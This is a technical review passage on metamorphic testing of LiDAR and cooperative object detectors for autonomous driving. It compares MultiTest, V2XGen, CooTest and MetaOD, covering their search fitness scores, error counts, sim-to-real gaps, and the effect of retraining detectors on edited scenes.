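Rendering errors can also hide a fault. To imitate a change from white to black paint, Pham and colleagues removed 60% of the points on each object, and the detectors found up to 23.5% fewer objects. If a tool renders a black car with as many points as a white one, the detector may find the car in the test but miss it on the road.

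A detector that misses a car because of 2 cm of noise has a weakness, since a real LiDAR produces such noise. But the miss may be unrelated to the edit the tester wanted to study. The tester can check this by rendering the same edit 20 times with different random noise. If the detector misses the car 19 times, noise is unlikely to be the cause. If it misses the car nine times, the car is close to the detection threshold, and one failed test is weak evidence that the car's position or heading caused the miss.

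The detector can also be inconsistent. Pham and colleagues found that PointRCNN's output differed by up to seven objects across repeated runs on the same scan. Such a detector can break a metamorphic relation even when the scan has not been edited. The researchers ran every detector five times on each input and averaged the results.

### Simulated scans compared with real ones

Noise tests show that small errors can matter, but they don't identify the errors a virtual LiDAR makes. In 2023, Manivasagam and colleagues compared real scans with simulated ones. They recreated twenty 20-second recordings from a Californian highway in simulation, with every vehicle in its recorded place, and ran the same detector on both versions.

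The detections on the real scan served as the correct answers, and the score was the share of them that the detector repeated on the simulated scan with an IoU of at least 0.7. With the basic simulator, the share was 0.80, so one in five detections had no match even though the scene was unchanged. The table gives the share for each simulator.

| Simulated scan | Share of real-scan detections repeated |
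|---|---|
| Basic simulator | 0.80 |
| Other vehicles held still during each sweep | 0.55 |
| Evenly spaced beams instead of calibrated ones | 0.76 |
| Artist-made vehicle models instead of models built from scans | 0.74 |
| Points removed where the real scan had none | 0.78 |
| Wrong distances replaced with those from the real scan | 0.90 |
| Both of the last two corrections | 0.93 |

Holding the vehicles still had by far the largest effect, but part of that effect probably comes from how the experiment measured agreement. The simulator put each vehicle where it was at the end of the 100 ms sweep. A car at 30 m/s covers up to 3 m in that time, and a shift of 0.71 m brings the IoU of a 4 m box below 0.7. In an insertion test, the tester computes the correct box from the same position as the points, so this mismatch doesn't arise, although the inserted car's points still lack the distortion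 caused by movement.

Changing only the vehicle models lowered the share from 0.80 to 0.74. This result applies more directly to MultiTest and V2XGen, which also insert ready-made 3D models. But Manivasagam and colleagues simulated the entire scan, while the two testing tools keep most of the recorded points. The errors from these tools should therefore be fewer and concentrated around the edited car.

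The study also found that a detector can get similar AP scores on real and simulated scans while making different mistakes on each. For the basic simulator, AP on the simulated scans differed from AP on the real scans by 0.047. For an improved version, the difference was slightly larger, at 0.056, even though the individual detections agreed better with those on the real scans. A tester who wants to know if rendering caused a failure therefore has to compare the detections car by car.

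Much more research on the gap between simulation and reality has appeared since then, but it rarely establishes whether the gap changes a test's result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies. Of these, 94% included some measurement or validation, but only 61 (26%) covered more than one of four areas: sensor data, the driving system's behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only sensor data can show that a simulated scan resembles a real one, but not that a detector that fails on the simulated scan would also fail on the real one. Even the 61 broader studies don't necessarily show which difference between simulation and reality caused a test to fail.

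### Putting the same car back

To check whether moving a car caused a failure, a tester can delete the car and put a 3D model in its old position. The same control works for turning a car. The table gives invented results for 200 recorded cars that the detector found before any edits. Each version of the scene adds one more possible cause of failure.

| Version of the scene | Cars missed | Added cause |
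|---|---|---|
| Recorded scan, run again | 2 | Randomness in the detector |
| Recorded scan with 2 cm of noise | 8 | Ordinary sensor error |
| Car deleted and re-inserted unchanged | 20 | The editing process and the 3D model |
| Car deleted and re-inserted at a 30° turn | 46 | The turn |

Without the other three versions, the tester might blame all 46 misses on the turn. Suppose 17 of these cars were also among the 20 that the detector missed after the unchanged re-insertion. The other 29, which it missed only after the turn, are the best candidates for a real fault. The tester should still render them several times, in case some are close to the detection threshold.

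Buburuzan applied this kind of control to a diffusion model, MObI, by testing objects it had regenerated in place. Manivasagam and colleagues did something similar for whole scenes and found that one detection in five was unmatched, so the baseline can be large. Padusinski and colleagues put a scanned mannequin back into its original scene, but they compared the scans rather than a detector's output.

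A newly inserted car has no recorded original, but the control can still provide a baseline. If the detector misses 10% of the cars that a tool re-inserts unchanged at around 30 m, a 10% miss rate for new cars at that distance is no evidence that the new traffic caused a problem, but a 30% miss rate would be.

However, this control can miss errors in the road and objects that the tool used to fill the gap. The re-inserted car hides almost the same area as the original, so the tool deletes most of the filling, and errors in it have little chance to affect the detector. When the tester moves the car elsewhere, those errors stay in the scene. To check the filling separately, a tester can erase a patch of recorded road with no car on it, as Ho and colleagues did, let the tool fill the patch, and run the detector again. If the detector then finds a new car or misses one it found before, the filling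 is probably the cause, unless the same change also appears when the tester reruns the detector on the original scan.

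## What faults have these tests found, and does retraining remove them?

MultiTest, V2XGen and similar tools have found between about 70 and several thousand errors per detector. The counts vary so much partly because the tools define errors differently, and partly because most of them search for scenes where the detector fails.

### Types of fault

Gao and colleagues count missed objects, location errors and false detections in MultiTest's scenes. An object is missed if no detected box overlaps it. A location error is a detected box that overlaps a real object with an IoU of 0.5 or less, and a false detection is one that overlaps no real object.

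The project's *research question* page shows examples of errors, including missed cars close to the self-driving car, a missed car that the detector had found before the edit, and false detections in the background.

Guo and colleagues use V2XGen to count two kinds of error that cooperation between vehicles should prevent. Occlusion errors are missed objects that are partly hidden from the ego vehicle, and long-range errors are missed objects more than 50 m from it. An object counts as missed if the system returns no box for it with an IoU above 0.5.

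Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2024) define a "misleading cooperation error" in *CooTest*, an earlier tool for cooperative detectors. In this error, the cooperative system misses an object that the ego vehicle finds from its own data alone, so the shared data has made the result worse.

These definitions overlap. Suppose a car 60 m ahead is 10% hidden by a lamp post, and the detector's box has an IoU of 0.4 with the car's true box. MultiTest would record one location error. V2XGen would record both an occlusion error and a long-range error, so adding its two totals counts some cars twice. CooTest would record an error only if the ego vehicle could on its own find the car.

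### How MultiTest searches for failures

Many random edits cause no error. MultiTest therefore runs the detector on each edited scene, computes a "fitness" score from its errors, and keeps an insertion only if the score rises. The score has three parts:

F_miss = sum of (1 − d/d_max) over all missed objects

F_false = sum of (1 − d/d_max) × p over all false detections

F_loc = the largest value of 1 − IoU among the remaining boxes

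Fitness = 0.5 F_miss + 0.25 F_false + 0.25 F_loc

Here d is the distance from the LiDAR, capped at its maximum range d_max, and p is the detector's confidence. Near objects count for more because missing one could cause a collision, and a confident false detection nearby could make the car brake hard. As published, the formula for F_loc compares every real box with every detected box, which would give 1 in almost any scene with two cars. Gao and colleagues presumably meant it to compare only matching pairs.

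Suppose d_max is 100 m. In the recorded scene, the detector finds every car, and its worst box has an IoU of 0.8, so the fitness is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. MultiTest inserts a car 20 m away. The detector finds it with an IoU of 0.9, so the fitness stays at 0.05 and MultiTest rejects the insertion. It then tries another position, also 20 m away, where the detector misses the car. The fitness rises to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.45, so MultiTest accepts the insertion. The edited scene becomes the starting point for the next car, which has to raise the fitness above 0.45.

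MultiTest can accept an insertion that exposes no error. If the detector finds the next car with an IoU of 0.7, the detection passes the usual threshold of 0.5. But F_loc rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the fitness rises to 0.475, so MultiTest keeps the car.

In the trial on 50 KITTI scenes, the search took an average of 7 to 17 attempts per scene to insert three cars, depending on the detector.

### How V2XGen ranks scenes

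V2XGen adds up an occlusion score for each missed object, which is high when the object is hidden from the ego vehicle but visible to the others. It combines this total, F_occ, with a score for distance:

F_far = sum of (d_ego/d_max) × (1 − d₁/d_max) × (1 − d₂/d_max) × … over all missed objects

Fitness = 0.5 F_occ + 0.5 F_far

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances from the object to the other connected vehicles. With a maximum range of 100 m, a missed car 60 m from the ego vehicle and 15 m from one other vehicle adds 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51 to F_far. A missed car 10 m from the ego vehicle and 40 m from the other adds only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. MultiTest's F_miss would reverse this ranking, scoring the first miss 0.4 and the second 0.9, because MultiTest gives priority to dangerous misses, whereas V2XGen looks for cases in which another vehicle should have helped.

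V2XGen applies one, two or three random edits to a scene and then scores its fitness. It keeps the best scenes in a list of fixed length. If the list is full and its lowest fitness is 0.30, V2XGen replaces the lowest-scoring scene with a new one that scores 0.51, but discards a new one that scores 0.20.

Unlike MultiTest, V2XGen doesn't compare the detector's results on the edited scene with its results on the recorded scene. If the detector already missed five distant cars in the recorded scene, the edited scene can rank high even though the edit caused no new errors. A high rank shows that a scene is hard for the detector, but not that the edit made it hard.

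### MultiTest's results

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested five detectors on edited versions of 200 recorded KITTI scenes. Four of them return 3D boxes: the fusion detectors EPNet, FConv and CLOCs, and the LiDAR detector Second. The table compares guided search with two alternatives, random insertion by MultiTest and the combination of MetaOD and TauLiM. The drops are in points of 3D AP, and all figures from edited scenes are averages of five runs.

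| Detector | AP on KITTI's benchmark | AP drop: guided / random / earlier tools | Missed objects: guided / random / earlier tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet | 89.5 | 10.25 / 0.52 / 0.17 | 49 / 31 / 4 |
| FConv | 90.4 | 32.31 / 20.34 / 4.36 | 178 / 135 / 23 |
| CLOCs | 89.4 | 22.64 / 5.77 / 2.02 | 153 / 90 / 10 |
| Second | 89.1 | 26.01 / 9.15 / 5.86 | 51 / 34 / 1 |
| Mean | 89.6 | 22.80 / 8.95 / 3.10 | 108 / 72 / 10 |

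The fifth detector, CasRCNN, returns only 2D boxes. Its 2D AP fell by 30.09 points with guided search and 20.98 with random insertion.

On the KITTI benchmark, the four 3D detectors score within 1.4 points of each other. They differ much more in the edited scenes, where FConv's score drops the most even though it has the best benchmark score. FConv's search of the point cloud depends on the image, so if it misses a car in the image, it may not detect that car at all.

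Guidance mainly helped MultiTest find missed objects. On average, the number of missed objects found rose from 72 to 108, while false detections rose from 45 to 50 and location errors from 35 to 36. The guided tests found 28% more errors in total than the random tests, but lowered AP by two and a half times as much. One possible reason is that the guided set contains fewer scenes, with more errors in each, because MultiTest drops a recorded scene if no insertion raises its fitness.

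### When shared data makes detection worse

The cooperative systems in the CooTest and V2XGen experiments share three kinds of data. Early Fusion shares raw scans, and Late Fusion shares finished boxes. V2VNet, V2X-ViT, AttFusion and F-Cooper share features, the intermediate numbers that a network computes from a scan.

CooTest alters the weather or the communication between vehicles and leaves the traffic unchanged. On the V2V4Real dataset, fog, snow and rain reduced AP by 20.6% to 22.3% on average. Replacing random parts of the shared features with noise reduced it by 20.3%, and replacing whole channels of features reduced it by 16%. Delays of up to 300 ms reduced it by 8.3%. Position errors of up to 20 cm along each axis, combined with heading errors of up to 2°, reduced it by only 1.8%.

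CooTest's metamorphic relation requires the detections to stay the same after these edits. This is too strict for the heaviest edits, which replace nearly all the shared features with noise, because no system could then find a car that only the other vehicle saw. Misleading cooperation errors are better evidence of a fault, because they include only cars that the ego vehicle finds by itself in the same edited scene.

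To search for these errors, Guo and colleagues rank scenes by

G = −(s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …) / (n_E × n_C),

and then normalise the result. The ego vehicle finds n_E boxes alone, and the cooperative system returns n_C. For each of the ego vehicle's boxes, s is the confidence and v is the share of the box that the cooperative system's boxes cover. A higher G should mean that more of the ego vehicle's confident detections have disappeared.

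However, dividing by n_C can reverse the ranking. Suppose the ego vehicle finds two cars with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. If the cooperative system returns exact boxes for both, G is −1.5/(2 × 2) = −0.375. If it returns only the first, G is −0.9/(2 × 1) = −0.45, so the scene without an error ranks higher.

Even so, selecting scenes by CooTest's ranking exposed at least 32% more misleading cooperation errors than random selection for every system. When Guo and colleagues kept 10% of the scenes, they found 1,202 errors for Late Fusion, against 454 in a random selection. For V2VNet the difference was much smaller, with 587 errors against 443, although AP was 15.9 in the ranked scenes and 53.1 in the random ones. Many false boxes could explain this, since they lower AP and raise G by increasing n_C.

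### V2XGen's results

Guo and colleagues made a pool of edited scenes from half of each dataset's test data and selected 15% of the scenes in three ways: by V2XGen's fitness, by CooTest's ranking, and at random. The table shows AttFusion's results, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Selection | AP | Occlusion errors | Long-range errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2V4Real | V2XGen | 52.8 | 1,695 | 855 |
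| V2V4Real | CooTest | 63.7 | 465 | 383 |
| V2V4Real | Random | 64.5 | 429 | 396 |
| V2XReal | V2XGen | 36.2 | 872 | 1,308 |
| V2XReal | CooTest | 52.0 | 502 | 900 |
| V2XReal | Random | 43.0 | 486 | 1,042 |

The other systems show a similar pattern. On V2XReal, V2XGen's selection contained about twice as many occlusion errors as the random selection for every system, and 19% to 34% more long-range errors. Long-range error rates could not rise much there because they were already high. AttFusion's error rate for distant objects was 87% in the randomly selected scenes, and guidance raised it to 90%.

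The comparison with CooTest favours V2XGen because V2XGen's fitness score adds up the same kinds of error that the table counts. CooTest's ranking is designed to find misleading cooperation errors, which this experiment didn't measure. On V2XReal, CooTest was worse than random selection at finding hard scenes, as all six systems had a higher AP and fewer long-range errors on the scenes it selected.

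A tester can direct V2XGen's search by changing the weights on occlusion and distance. With equal weights, the search found 2,012 occlusion errors and 1,452 long-range errors for F-Cooper on V2V4Real. With all the weight on occlusion, it found 2,296 and 715, and with all the weight on distance, it found 1,509 and 1,815.

Guo and colleagues ranked the five edits by how much each reduced AP, with rotation reducing it the most and insertion the least, but they gave no figures.

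### MetaOD's results

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* reports failures in 38,345 of the 292,206 images that MetaOD generated for eight 2D detectors. Four of the detectors were commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and the other four were publicly available models. The failure rate ranged from 10.5% for one of the public models to 15.6% for Amazon's service. The test cost about $538 in fees.

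All the images came from 500 everyday photographs, so many of the failures are variations on the same scenes. MetaOD also made 9,386 of the 38,345 failing images by moving an object that had already caused a failure. A tester can easily collect failing images this way, but they probably come from far fewer separate weaknesses.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

A guided search keeps scenes because the detector does badly on them, so its results overstate how often the detector fails. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 edited scenes and the detector makes an error in 100 of them. If the tester keeps the 150 scenes where the detector does worst, including all 100 failures, the failure rate among those scenes is 67%, compared with 10% in the full set.

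In the V2V4Real results, the choice of edited scenes lowered AttFusion's AP much more than the editing alone did. AP was 65.0 on unedited scenes from the other half of the test data, 64.5 on randomly selected edited scenes, and 52.8 on edited scenes that V2XGen selected.

Guo and colleagues edited the second half of each dataset to check the effects of retraining. Before retraining, all six systems had an AP 2.4 to 9.5 points higher on the edited V2XReal scenes than on the recorded scenes they came from. V2XGen's filter may have contributed to the higher scores, because it favours cars that are easy to detect. The V2XReal figures need some caution, because Early Fusion scored 65.9 on the edited scenes from the second half but only 52.4 on randomly selected edited scenes from the first half.

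Zhou and Sun's Apollo experiment used randomly chosen frames, which avoids the bias of a guided search. But a random sample of edited scenes still isn't a sample of real traffic, because the tool determines where the cars go. An error count also doesn't measure how many errors would affect driving. A filter such as Speth and colleagues' lane test might remove most of the counted errors.

### Retraining on edited scenes

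Testers know the correct boxes for the edited scenes, so they can add those scenes to a detector's training data. For each detector, Gao and colleagues generated 1,000 scenes with MultiTest, added 200 of them to KITTI's training data, and retrained the detector for 40 epochs (passes through the data). They then tested it on the other 800.

Retraining on scenes edited with guidance raised the average AP across 2D and 3D results from 69.08 to 86.17, a gain of 17 points, or 24% in relative terms. For 3D boxes alone, AP rose from 65.4 to 80.9. Retraining on randomly edited scenes raised it to 78.3, so guiding the edits added less than 3 of the 15.5 points.

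The gain also includes a selection effect. If a search chose the test scenes because the original detector failed on them, another detector of the same quality would probably do better on them, so a new search against the retrained detector would be a fairer test. But this effect can't explain most of the gain, because detectors retrained on scenes from MetaOD, TauLiM or both reached an average AP of only about 69 to 74.

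A more serious limitation is that MultiTest used the same collection of car models to make both the new training scenes and the test scenes. The detectors may have learned to recognise features of rendered cars, such as windows that let no laser light through. Gao and colleagues report no results for the retrained detectors on unedited KITTI scenes, so their experiment doesn't show how retraining affected the detection of real cars.

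### Results on real scenes

Guo and colleagues retrained each system for ten epochs on edited scenes from the first half of the test data, then tested it on both edited and unedited scenes from the second half. AttFusion's AP on edited scenes rose from 62.6 to 74.0 on V2V4Real and from 50.9 to 67.1 on V2XReal. The table gives AP on the unedited scenes before retraining and after retraining on randomly selected or guided scenes.

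| System | V2V4Real: before / random / guided | V2XReal: before / random / guided |
|---|---|---|
| Early Fusion | 59.4 / 62.5 / 64.5 | 56.9 / 61.6 / 62.7 |
| Late Fusion | 55.2 / 68.1 / 68.4 | 54.9 / 63.1 / 65.3 |
| V2VNet | 64.4 / 68.0 / 70.5 | 59.9 / 63.2 / 65.3 |
| V2X-ViT | 64.7 / 70.4 / 73.4 | 40.3 / 55.3 / 58.8 |
| AttFusion | 65.0 / 70.8 / 74.6 | 47.0 / 58.5 / 61.5 |
| F-Cooper | 60.7 / 66.3 / 68.8 | 55.0 / 62.7 / 64.9 |
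| Mean | 61.6 / 67.7 / 70.0 | 52.3 / 60.7 / 63.1 |

Every system improved on real scans, which makes this stronger evidence than MultiTest's. As with MultiTest, random selection also produced most of the gain, and guidance added a little over 2 points on each dataset. For some systems, that difference is within the variation between runs. V2X-ViT's scores on V2V4Real, for example, varied by about 3 points either way.

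The edits may explain only part of the gain. An edited scene is still mostly real data, and these scenes came from test recordings that the systems hadn't trained on, so retraining gave the systems new real streets as well as new cars. Guo and colleagues also split the recordings at random. If they split them frame by frame, a system may have trained on a scan taken a fraction of a second before one it was tested on.

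The retraining experiment lacks a control that retrains each system for ten epochs on the same scenes without the edits. If AttFusion reached an AP of 70 on V2V4Real with that control, the edits would account for only 4.6 points of its 9.6-point gain.

Wang and Su included such a control when they retrained a 2D detector with MetaOD's images. They trained it on 900 driving photographs, then continued training it in three ways and tested each version on 100 unedited photographs. Mean AP was 9.3 when they continued with the original photographs alone, 10.5 when they added 900 edited images that had caused failures, and 8.6 when they added 900 edited images without checking whether those had caused failures.

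This suggests that the choice of edited images matters, though the test set was small and the detector was weak. Wang and Su also reused the labels of the original photographs, so each inserted object wrongly counted as background in training.

Retraining on CooTest's scenes helped less on real data. It raised AP on the edited scenes by 7.7% to 22.7%, but the average gain on unedited scenes was 3.1%, and F-Cooper became slightly worse. Weather and communication noise add no new cars, so the detectors may have learned less from these scenes that was useful in normal conditions.

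### The errors that remain

None of this retraining removed all the faults. Retraining with CooTest cut misleading cooperation errors by between 26% and 76%, but F-Cooper still made 2,954 of them, down from 12,293.

Retraining on V2XGen's scenes reduced occlusion errors more than long-range errors. On unedited V2V4Real scenes, AttFusion's occlusion errors fell from 1,137 to 458, and its long-range errors fell from 912 to 737. Late Fusion's long-range errors rose slightly, from 560 to 563.

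Guo and colleagues suggest that position errors in the V2V4Real recordings may have limited the improvement from retraining, since adding edited scenes can't align the scans. Retraining is also limited for distant cars, because it can't supply LiDAR points that the sensor never received.
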